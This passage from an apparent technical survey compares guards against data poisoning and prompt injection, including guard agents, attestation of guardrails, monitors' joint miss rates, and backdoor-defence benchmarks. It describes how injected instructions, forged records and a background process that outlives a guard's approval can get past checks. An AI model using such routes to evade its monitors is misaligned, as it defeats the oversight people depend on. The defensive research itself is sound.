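When the readings were altered, the decision check alone was worse than no check. The false readings indicated immediate maintenance, but on 102 of the 300 queries the unguarded planner chose an inspection instead, a cautious choice that happened to be harmless. The decision check rejected these inspections and made the planner follow the false readings. A guard that enforces agreement with corrupted evidence can therefore help an attack succeed.

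The 0% success rate for planted text follows from the design, because a text attack counts as successful if the decision differs from the rule, and the guard rejects every such decision. The result confirms that the software worked as intended. The planner also broke the rule on 41% of clean queries, so for this decision the system might as well use the rule and skip the planner. The planner still chooses parts, technicians and dates, which the check does not cover. Attacks on those choices succeeded 16% of the time with both checks and 18% with neither. A further check on where each value came from stopped all of these attacks, but sent 24% of these queries to a person.

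An attacker can also trigger the guard on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues made the readings obviously implausible and forced the guard to escalate 96.1% of cases, which would leave people to handle nearly all of them. The checks take about a tenth of a millisecond, while the planner takes a median of 22.8 seconds to answer.

The method works only for quantities with known physical limits, and most predictions have none. For example, a classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so checking that range would never reveal an error.

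### Screening an answer before release

Guards for chatbots usually compare an answer with a written policy. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs for guarding against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. In the first design, the main model writes an answer, and a guard agent checks it for leaked secrets, forbidden content and broken formatting rules before releasing it. In the second, a coordinator agent reads the request first. It gives a fixed refusal if the request looks like an attack and otherwise passes the request to the main model.

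When the coordinator screens a request and refuses it, the main model doesn't have to generate an answer. But the coordinator has to predict what the main model will do, and a harmless-looking request can still lead to a harmful action. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that output checks can catch such cases but use more time and computation, because they have to wait for the answer and process more text. If the model can send emails or run commands while it works, the guard also has to check each action before it happens.

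Hossain and colleagues collected 55 attacks in eight categories, including encoded commands and orders to ignore earlier instructions. They tested the attacks on two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, in 400 runs, half of them without a guard. They used a simple filter that matched known patterns as a comparison.

| Guard | Runs without guard | Successful attacks | Runs with guard | Successful attacks |
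|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Coordinator before the model | 50 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Guard agent after the model | 50 | 15 | 50 | 0 |

These results cannot show which position is better. The pattern filter also stopped every attack, but its patterns came from the same collection of attacks. The coordinator and the guard agent each faced only 15 different attacks, repeated to make 50 runs. Hossain and colleagues write that legitimate requests still worked, but they report no false positive rate. A guard that refused every request would also have let no attacks through.

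A guard agent is less independent than a physical limit because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, it still reads the text it judges. It also has little basis for judging facts. It can recognise a password in an answer, but it needs a reliable record to check a date.

### Why a checker needs the source

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured what happens when a model has to rely on another model's report. They wrote short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers. An attacking model tried to convince a worker model of the wrong answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, the model that gives the final answer. The aggregator saw neither the passage nor the attack.

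Wang and Mannby tested five aggregators on 150 to 180 questions each, 780 in total:

- With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors.
- With a worker under attack, each aggregator was wrong on 94.7% to 98.0% of its questions. The worker accepted the wrong answer 757 times, and the aggregators repeated it 751 times.
- With the same corrupted reports plus the original passage, the aggregators again made no errors on the 780 questions.

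The aggregators included strong models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Because the facts were fictional and the report was the only evidence they had, the aggregators' errors do not reflect poor judgement. A guard that sees only a summary likewise has no other evidence to check it against, however capable its model is.

The problem also appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a main model can delegate work to a cheaper one. The task was to answer a question from a store of 35 files, five of them forged. The forgeries could be detected because they were older than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked the catalogue line found in every genuine record. Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and to 75 of 180 when it had to delegate the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5.

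Delegating the reading to Haiku removed much of the evidence of forgery. Opus noticed the missing catalogue information every time it read the files itself, but Haiku reported it in only 96 of 180 cases, and the system still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96. When a second copy of Opus read the files instead, the system made no errors in 180 trials, so the weaker reader mattered more than delegation itself.

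Wang and Mannby also tried two simple defences in a working agent system, with 40 trials each. Without a defence, the system gave the forged answer 15 times. A verifier that required the reader to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and one that warned that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance. The warning may have worked because the genuine record was still in the store, where a suspicious reader could find it.

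Neither defence would help much against a better forgery. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from a simple forged correction, Opus accepted it in 175 of 180 cases, even when it read the files itself. Access to the source protects a checker only if the attacker cannot write to the source or the checker can tell genuine records from forged ones.

### Proving that a guard ran

Users of an online agent usually have to trust the developer's claim that a guard checks the agent's answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) replaces this claim with an attestation, a signed statement from a trusted execution environment. This environment is a protected area of a computer that isolates the program inside it and can certify which program is running.

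1. The developer publishes the guard's code, including a wrapper program that sends the agent's messages through the guard, and loads it into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of this code.
3. The developer adds the agent, which can remain secret.
4. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the code and a hash of the request and answer.
5. The user recomputes both hashes from the published code and the conversation, and checks the signature with the hardware platform's public key.

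A valid attestation shows that the published guard code ran when the agent produced the answer, and that nobody changed the answer afterwards. Jin and colleagues changed the guard's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. They did not try to break the hardware's protection.

The user still has to trust Amazon, whose cloud service supplied the protected area. The test system also called external services for its language models, including the content guard. The attestation shows how the program called these services, but not what happened inside them. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed statement left out the request, so it did not link the answer to the user's question.

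Running inside the protected area made the guard and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The required server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of $8.

An attestation does not show that the guard's verdict was right, just as a signature on training data does not show that the labels are correct. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the content guard, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, so the other 46% could have reached users with a valid attestation. Only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the published guard and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

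Newer designs sign more of the process. *KNOX* (2026) produces a signed statement for every model call and every decision by its monitor, so a verifier can follow a whole task. These statements still cover only what passes through the monitor. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect, and conclude that five bypass every type of control they studied that runs outside the operating system's kernel. For example, an agent can start a background process that keeps acting after the guard has approved the original command. They tested only four of the 15 routes and derived the results for the rest from the designs.

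## Caught attacks, false alarms and the use of both guards together

A guard's recall and false positive rate do not tell a developer how many of its alarms are real. That also depends on how common attacks are. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of items that are manipulated, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the share of all items that are manipulated and caught. The denominator adds the share of all items that are clean but flagged by mistake.

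### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a filter with TraceGuard's average rates, 98.4% recall and 5.4% false positives, screens a million training samples.

| Poisons in the data | Poisons removed | Clean samples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54,000 | 0% |
| 250 | 246 | 53,987 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 4,920 | 53,730 | 8.4% |
| 50,000 | 49,200 | 51,300 | 49.0% |

The filter removes more than 50,000 clean samples whether or not anyone attacks. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned samples, the filter removes about 220 clean samples for every poisoned one. If the attacker adds 50,000 poisoned samples, about half of what the filter removes is poisoned.

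A quick way to check such figures is to divide the recall by the false positive rate. The ratio here is 18.2, so a flag makes the odds that a sample is poisoned 18.2 times higher. With 250 poisoned samples in a million, the odds are 1 to 3,999 before the flag and about 1 to 219 after it. The calculation uses fixed values for both rates, but TraceGuard's recall changed sharply with the poisoning rate.

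*SAGE* (2026) describes a better filter, which compares training samples with verified examples. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of attacks without a trigger and discarded less than 2% of the data, or under 1,000 images. Even if that figure excludes the poisons, about a third of the images removed were poisons.

A prediction guard usually faces even longer odds. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks.

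| Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Clean requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | 5.4% | 98 | 53,995 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a person who reviews the alarms sees 111 false ones for each attack. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of requests that are attacks.

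### Choosing a threshold by cost

Low precision can be acceptable if a missed attack costs far more than a false alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is manipulated, $C_m$ the cost of missing an attack and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The guard should flag the item if letting it through has the higher expected cost, $pC_m > (1-p)C_f$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a false alarm costs $1 and a missed attack costs $1,000, the guard should flag every request that has more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being an attack. Nearly all the alarms close to that threshold will be false, but raising them still costs less on average than letting those requests through.

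Most guards produce a suspicion score instead of a probability. The developer can then measure the recall and false positive rate at several thresholds and compare the expected cost per item:

$$\pi(1-r)C_m + (1-\pi)fC_f$$

This invented example uses the same costs and 10,000 requests, one of which is an attack.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Cost of missed attacks | Cost of false alarms | Total |
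|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0% | 0% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | $400 | $10 | $410 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | $20 | $1,000 | $1,020 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest, and the low one costs more than having no guard. Lowering the threshold saves money as long as the damage it prevents exceeds the cost of the extra false alarms. Going from high to middle prevents $300 of damage and adds $190 in false alarms, but going from middle to low prevents only $80 of damage and adds $800 in false alarms. If a missed attack cost $20,000, the low threshold would be the cheapest, at $1,400.

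The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The attacker decides how often to attack and may attack more when the guard becomes lenient. The false positive rate also depends on the clean data used to measure it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set several guards for language models to block 1% of one collection of ordinary instructions, and found that the guards blocked a different share of other harmless collections.

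The harm from a poisoned sample that a training-data guard misses depends on how many others it has missed. One may do nothing by itself, but the hundredth may complete a backdoor. The developer therefore has to weigh the clean samples the guard removes against the damage that all the remaining poisoned samples could do together.

### What a false alarm costs before and after training

Wrongly removing a training sample hardly matters if thousands of similar samples remain, but if only a few remain, the model may get worse at that kind of case for every later user until the developer retrains it. Nobody receives a message that something is missing.

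A wrongly blocked prediction affects one person immediately, for example when a bank refuses a legitimate payment. That person can complain, and a reviewer can release the payment. But the guard checks every new request, so it can make the same mistake again the next day.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured a similar contrast in an AI agent's memory, using only harmless conversations. One filter checked each conversation turn before the agent stored anything from it, and wrongly blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%). Another checked each stored memory whenever the agent retrieved it, and wrongly dropped 2.2% of the retrieved memories. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. If the errors had been independent, about 20% of questions would have lost one. The lower figure suggests that the drops were concentrated on certain questions.

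A blind audit of 50 sampled memories that had been dropped found a reason in the content for dropping only 2. The agent's accuracy still showed no detectable loss, with a change of +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), so most of the dropped memories were probably unnecessary for the answers. The two filters used different prompts and had different information, so their timing may not explain the difference between 0.4% and 2.2%.

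False alarms can also make a system nearly useless. Bhowmik cites a test in which a detector for planted instructions reduced GPT-4o's performance on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. Training-data filters can do comparable harm. In *SAGE*'s backdoor tests, the only rival filter with a significantly lower attack success rate discarded so much data that the trained model's accuracy fell below 50%.

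### Clean data that guards remove most often

A guard that searches for unusual samples will also find some that are valid. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on clean data from CC3M, it removed 5.00% of all samples, but 43.46% of those that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three of its six features. TraceGuard is designed to pick such samples, but these were all clean, so agreement between features does not rule out a false alarm. The pattern did not hold in every clean collection they tested.

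Rare classes are at particular risk of being wrongly filtered out. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a filter called BaDLoss, which tracks how well a model fits each sample during training. When a class has few examples, these measurements can become unstable, and the filter may flag the class as poison. The paper warns of this problem but does not measure it, and adds that removing samples can do outsized harm to rare classes. In Alsalem's air pollution test, the filter made the same kind of error when it discarded genuine pollution peaks, which made the forecasts measurably worse.

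An average false positive rate can hide such losses. Suppose a dataset of a million clean photographs includes 1,000 of a rare road sign. If a filter removes 5% of the other photographs and 40% of the rare ones, its overall false positive rate is 5.04%. The trained model's overall accuracy will hardly change either, because the sign is also rare in the test set. Measuring the false positive rate for each class would reveal the problem. The developer could then limit how much the filter deletes from any one class, or ask a person to check what it flags in the affected classes. But if the filter deletes less from rare classes, attackers have a reason to hide poison in them.

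### A game over filter strength

A fixed threshold also gives the attacker something to aim at. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed this as a game. The defender deletes every sample that lies farther than a chosen distance from its class centre, and the attacker chooses where to place a fixed number of poisons. The model makes these assumptions:

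- Both sides choose at the same time.
- A poison outside the filter's radius has no effect. Inside it, a poison does more damage the farther it lies from the centre.
- A smaller radius removes more genuine samples, which lowers accuracy.
- The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.
- The poisons do not noticeably move the centre.

The defender's total loss is

$$U = \sum_{r_i \leq \theta} E(r_i, n_i) + \Gamma(\theta)$$

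where $\theta$ is the filter's radius, $E(r_i, n_i)$ is the damage from $n_i$ poisons at distance $r_i$, and $\Gamma(\theta)$ is the cost of the genuine samples removed.

In a small invented example, the defender has two filters. The loose one lowers accuracy by 1 point because it removes some clean data, and the tight one lowers it by 4. Distant poisons do 10 points of damage but pass only the loose filter. Close poisons do 4 points of damage and pass both. The table gives the total loss in points.

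| | Distant poisons | Close poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 11 | 5 |
| Tight filter | 4 | 8 |

If the defender always uses the loose filter, the attacker chooses distant poisons. The defender then does better with the tight filter, so the attacker switches to close poisons. Against these, the tight filter removes clean data without catching the poisons, so the defender returns to the loose filter and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one side could always gain by changing its choice alone.

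The defender can break the cycle by choosing a filter at random, with a 40% chance of the loose one and a 60% chance of the tight one. The defender then loses an average of 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.8 points to distant poisons and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 points to close ones. The best fixed choice, the tight filter, loses 8 points to an attacker who expects it. The attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities, but would gain from knowing which filter the defender has drawn.

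Ou and Samavi proved that a randomised equilibrium exists in their model and concluded that a fixed one is "very unlikely". A fixed equilibrium can exist only if the distance at which poisons start to do harm exactly equals the radius at which tightening the filter stops being worthwhile.

One experiment tested random choice of filter strength on 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Choosing with almost equal probability between a filter that removes 5.8% of the data and one that removes 15.7% gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Choosing among three strengths gave 86.1%. Both accuracies were higher than that of any fixed filter against an attacker who knew its strength. Using three strengths instead of two classified only about seven more of the 1,381 test emails correctly, and the experiment covered one dataset and one kind of model.

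Randomising protects the defender only on average. A developer who trains a single model draws only once, and in the example could still lose 11 points. The analysis also assumes that the class centre stays fixed, although an attacker may be able to move it. It further assumes that damage grows with each poisoned example, although a backdoor may need a minimum number of them to work.

### When miss rates multiply

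Developers often justify a second guard by multiplying. If each guard misses 10% of attacks, the two together should miss 1%. This is correct only if an attack that passes one guard is no more likely than any other to pass the second. For two guards that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for the share of attacks that both miss:

$$P = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

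Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If each guard misses 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time when the correlation is zero, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, where the second guard catches nothing that the first misses.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps on 560 actions that a guard for AI agents should block.

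| Pair of guards | Miss rates alone | Expected if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two language models. Some actions are harder to judge, and the two models tended to miss the same ones. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it, so it is unclear whether the models also share a specific weakness. The fixed rules match patterns in the text and use no model. Their misses showed no detectable correlation with those of the language models, but there were only seven joint misses, too few to prove independence.

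Independence alone does not make a guard useful. The rules missed 52.9% on actions involving cloud systems and software deployment, which they did not cover well. Adding rules for cloud systems lowered their overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed, so judging them only by the lower miss rate would have overestimated their value.

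Miss rates also depend on what happens to actions referred to a person. One language model referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops them all and 9.8% if they all go ahead without review.

Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the guards. An attacker who knows both guards can deliberately look for an attack that both miss. Koh and colleagues built attacks that got past several training-data filters at once. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

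Two guards can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the particular attack. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates such common causes from independent failures. If a common cause disables both guards with probability $q_c$, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the chance that both fail is

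$$q_c + (1-q_c)\,q_1q_2$$

If a training-data guard and a prediction guard each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. If a common cause also makes both fail 0.5% of the time, the total rises to 0.51%, about 50 times as much. That cause might be an encoder that both guards use, or a supposedly clean reference set that an attacker has altered.

The two guards also do not cover the same attacks. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers had tested checks on incoming inputs only against backdoors with triggers. They expect some of these checks to work against poisoning aimed at one target, but believe none can detect poisoning that lowers accuracy in general. A prediction guard that relies on these checks would have a 100% miss rate against that kind of poisoning, so adding it to the screening guard would not lower the combined miss rate. A guard with independent evidence,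 such as a map of road signs, could still catch some of the resulting errors.

### Why false alarms add up

An attack gets past two guards only if both miss it, but a clean item triggers an alarm if either guard flags it. The combined false positive rate is the sum of the two guards' rates minus the share of clean items that both flag, so it is at least as high as the higher of the two rates.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports results for two monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. Together they flagged 1.8% of harmless requests and missed 108 of 344 test requests. Raising the thresholds to bring the pair's false positive rate back to 1% increased the misses to 163, compared with the 149 expected if the two monitors' misses were independent. Part of the apparent benefit of a second monitor therefore comes from allowing more false alarms.

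Averaging the two monitors' suspicion rankings worked better for this pair, with 133 misses at the same false positive rate. But averaging worsened the results for every pair that included one particularly weak monitor.

Estimates from separate tests can also be too optimistic. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards for a language model, the false refusal rate estimated from individual measurements was 60%, but the assembled system's rate was 83%. The safeguards ran in sequence, and some altered the text that later ones received.

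False alarms from a training-data guard remove samples, while those from a prediction guard block predictions, so they do not combine into one rate. A developer who uses both guards has both losses, and they may affect the same people. If the training-data guard deletes many photographs of a rare sign, the model becomes less reliable on that sign, and a prediction guard that flags unusual predictions may block predictions about it more often.

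### How much removing most of the poison helps

The simple multiplication of miss rates does not work for the two guards, because they never judge the same item. The first sees training samples and the second sees inputs to the finished model. What connects them is the number of poisons left after filtering, $k$. With both guards in place, the attack success rate is

$$A = s(k) \times m$$

where $s(k)$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the model would give the attacker's answer, and $m$ is the share of those answers that the prediction guard lets through.

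Cutting the number of poisons by 90% may reduce $s(k)$ by much more or much less than 90%. Tran and colleagues nearly eliminated one backdoor although almost a quarter of its poisons remained. TraceGuard removed nine tenths of the poisons in the caption attack ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack did not weaken at all. Other effects fade gradually. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues on preference data, which is used to teach a language model which of two answers is better. Poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data measurably changed the model's behaviour. The effect grew with the logarithm of the amount of poison, so each tenfold cut in the poison would remove the same amount of the effect.

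Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned training examples, which would make the attack succeed 90% of the time if there were no guards. The data guard removes 90% of the examples, leaving 50, and the prediction guard lets through 10% of the attacker's answers.

| How the attack depends on the poison | Success after filtering | Success with both guards |
|---|---|---|
| It needs at least 250 poisons | 0% | 0% |
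| It loses 30 percentage points per tenfold cut | 60% | 6% |
| It needs only 40 poisons | 90% | 9% |

The prediction guard alone would leave a success rate of 9%. Adding a training-data guard with 90% recall removes all of that 9% in the first case and none of it in the last. Multiplying the 90% success rate without guards by the two guards' miss rates would give 0.9%, which doesn't match the result in any of the three cases.

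The prediction guard's miss rate may also change when the first guard removes poison. STRIP, for example, has trouble detecting weakened triggers. If partial filtering leaves a weaker backdoor, the attack will succeed less often, but the prediction guard may miss a larger share of the attempts that do succeed.

### A layered defence for mobile networks

Open RAN is a way of building mobile networks from components by different suppliers. A controller receives measurements from the base stations, and applications running on it adjust the network, typically once a second. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, protected such a controller with three guards:

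- A message inspector searches incoming messages for the signatures of 100 known attacks.
- A telemetry detector, a small neural network, looks for false measurements in sequences of ten records.
- An integrity check regularly compares a hash of each running application with the expected value.

The inspector caught every malicious message, as expected when the test attacks were on its list. The integrity check detected every attempt to inject code. The telemetry detector had the hardest task, a test in which the attacker multiplied the average and spread of some users' measurements by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5.

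| Strength of the attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

These false positive rates are far lower than those of most guards for images or text. If one record in 10,000 were false, the precision at a strength of 1.2 would be about 50%. The false positive rate of 0.01% is rounded, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, which would put the precision between 40% and 66%.

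The number of false alarms could still be large. A network with 500 users that each produce one record a second generates 43.2 million records a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% means 4,320 false alarms a day. If the controller only drops the suspicious record, little data is lost, because the next record arrives a second later. But the framework also lets operators block a base station after a large deviation, and a false alarm would then affect every user connected to it.

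Alimohammadi and colleagues trained the detector on emulated data containing injected anomalies and tested it on the same kind of attack. They acknowledge that it could miss slow, stealthy changes. Their term for the attack, "telemetry poisoning", can be misleading because the false data are live inputs to the controller, and none of the three guards screens training samples.

Using both guards widens coverage but adds little redundancy, because each deals with a different threat. If the telemetry detector misses a false measurement, the other guard is not designed to catch it, so multiplying their miss rates does not give the miss rate of the combined system. The team tested the guards together only for delay, which was below 8 milliseconds with 50 users and below 80 milliseconds with 500. They did not measure how many attacks the combined system stopped.

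### No joint test of both guards

No published study appears to have put a training-data guard and a prediction guard into one system and measured them separately and together. The closest is *Landseer*, which tested more than 700 combinations of 11 defences, including outlier removal before training, on CIFAR-10. Its tools for deployed models do things such as identify stolen copies or explain predictions, but none is a prediction guard.

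Its results do show that defences at different stages affect each other. Tools applied before or during training changed the performance of other tools in more than 95% of combinations. Removing outliers before training and then training on attacked images improved the scores of both defences by more than 5%. But when the defence against poisoned data came after training, it conflicted with training on attacked images.

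Bhowmik combined two filters on an agent's memory, one before storage and one at retrieval, which resembles the arrangement of the two guards. The first filter increased token use by 1.5%, the second by 3.0%, and both together by 4.5%. But the conversations contained no attacks, so the experiment could not show whether the second filter would catch attacks that the first had missed.

A direct test of the two guards together would need two models, one trained on poisoned data and one on the same data after filtering. Running each with and without the prediction guard would give four attack success rates. Comparing the prediction guard's miss rate on the two models would show whether filtering makes the remaining attacks harder to catch. The test would also need an attacker who knows about both guards, and a count of the clean samples and predictions wrongly rejected in each class.

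## How much robustness the guards add in tests

Most results for individual guards come from their designers, who also choose the datasets, attacks and settings, so a developer can't easily compare results across guards. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and then tested 16 defences themselves.

### Five guards under the same conditions

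The tests used three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). Abad and colleagues combined these with four network designs, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and also ran every defence on clean data. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing.

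Five of the 16 defences are guards in the sense used here. Three filter the training data:

- Spectral signatures removes samples that stick out along one direction.
- Incompatibility clustering groups samples by whether training on some helps a model learn the others.
- Metasift searches for a subset of the data that contains no poison.

The other two check inputs at prediction time. Scale-Up amplifies the image and tests whether the prediction stays the same. BadExpert extracts the backdoor from the model and uses it to recognise inputs with the trigger.

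On MNIST, the simplest trigger succeeded almost every time against undefended models. Spectral signatures, incompatibility clustering and BadExpert mostly preserved clean accuracy but did not reduce the attack success rate. The next table shows averages over attacks and network designs for the two harder datasets.

| Dataset and guard | Clean accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
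|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, spectral signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100, incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 55.9% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Metasift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 47.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Scale-Up | 62.4% | 48.6% | 78.0% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-100, BadExpert | 82.4% | 66.8% | 87.9% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet-1K, spectral signatures | 0.1% | 83.5% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, Metasift | 70.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
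| ImageNet-1K, Scale-Up | 20.2% | 78.9% | 87.1% | 19.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, BadExpert | 78.7% | 58.4% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

Incompatibility clustering has no ImageNet-1K row because it did not finish within ten hours.

On CIFAR-100, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time on average without a defence. Averaged over the four poisoning rates, they succeeded 70% of the time with spectral signatures, 74% with incompatibility clustering, 68% with Scale-Up and 82% with BadExpert. The comparison is rough because the averages leave out failed runs, which may also be why BadExpert seems to raise clean accuracy above the 80% of undefended models. Still, these numbers give little evidence of much protection. Even the old and highly visible BadNets trigger succeeded 93.8% of the time against incompatibility clustering.

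Metasift lowered the average attack success rate to 37%, but its models classified only 12% of clean images correctly, so it stopped the attacks largely by ruining the model. On ImageNet-1K, the attacks almost never succeeded, and clean accuracy was 71%, slightly above the 69% of undefended models. No other defence in the comparison achieved this. Metasift is probably very sensitive to its settings, since its accuracy was much lower on 100 classes than on ImageNet-1K's 1,000. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them.

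Guards can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. In such runs on ImageNet-1K, spectral signatures reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and Scale-Up reduced it to 20.2%. Scale-Up also had an attack success rate of 33.4% in these runs, although nobody had planted a backdoor, so some of its results may reflect a faulty set-up.

The number of classes may explain some of the failures. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 5% of the dataset and gives every poison the same label, that class contains 2,500 poisons and 500 genuine images, so five sixths of it is poison. A filter that looks for a small group of outliers would then be more likely to delete the genuine images. On ImageNet-1K, a poisoning rate of 0.5% produces about the same proportion. When Tran and colleagues introduced spectral signatures, they added at most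 500 poisons to a class of 5,000.

Guards can also perform poorly when class sizes are uneven. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made some digit classes in MNIST much smaller than others and relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as the largest one. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poisons. At a ratio of 100 it caught 31.5%, and at 200 only 0.1%. Scale-Up still caught every poison at a ratio of 100, but it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues were promoting their own filter, so they had a reason to look for conditions in which older ones fail. But the conditions are realistic, since few real datasets have classes of equal size.

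Test results also vary by chance from run to run. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using the BadNets attack at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. A designer who reports a single good run could therefore unintentionally mislead readers.

### How researchers usually test defences

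The review of 183 papers helps explain why published results look so much better. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The five attacks they used most often date from 2021 or earlier. Most of the attacks relied on visible triggers and wrong labels, while clean-label attacks were rare.

About 58% of the papers in the review considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that such tests almost never happen. Defences are often much less effective against adaptive attackers, so the results in the other 42% of papers are probably too optimistic.

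Many papers also leave out a defence's drawbacks. Only about 5% reported running time. About 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the defence removed only the backdoor or also most of the model's ability, as Metasift did on CIFAR-100. Most papers also did not discuss what happens when the defence runs on a clean model.

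Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and 33% work during training. Methods that act before training and methods that combine two stages together make up less than 5%, and less than 1% of defences cover all stages.

### Bounding the damage after filtering

Tests can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. But a certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of damage. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate for a developer who removes outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the remaining data.

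Their bound uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits a sample. Suppose there are $n$ clean samples, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisons, and the filter accepts only samples in some set $F$. Then for any candidate model $\theta$, the average loss of the model that the developer ends up with is at most about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

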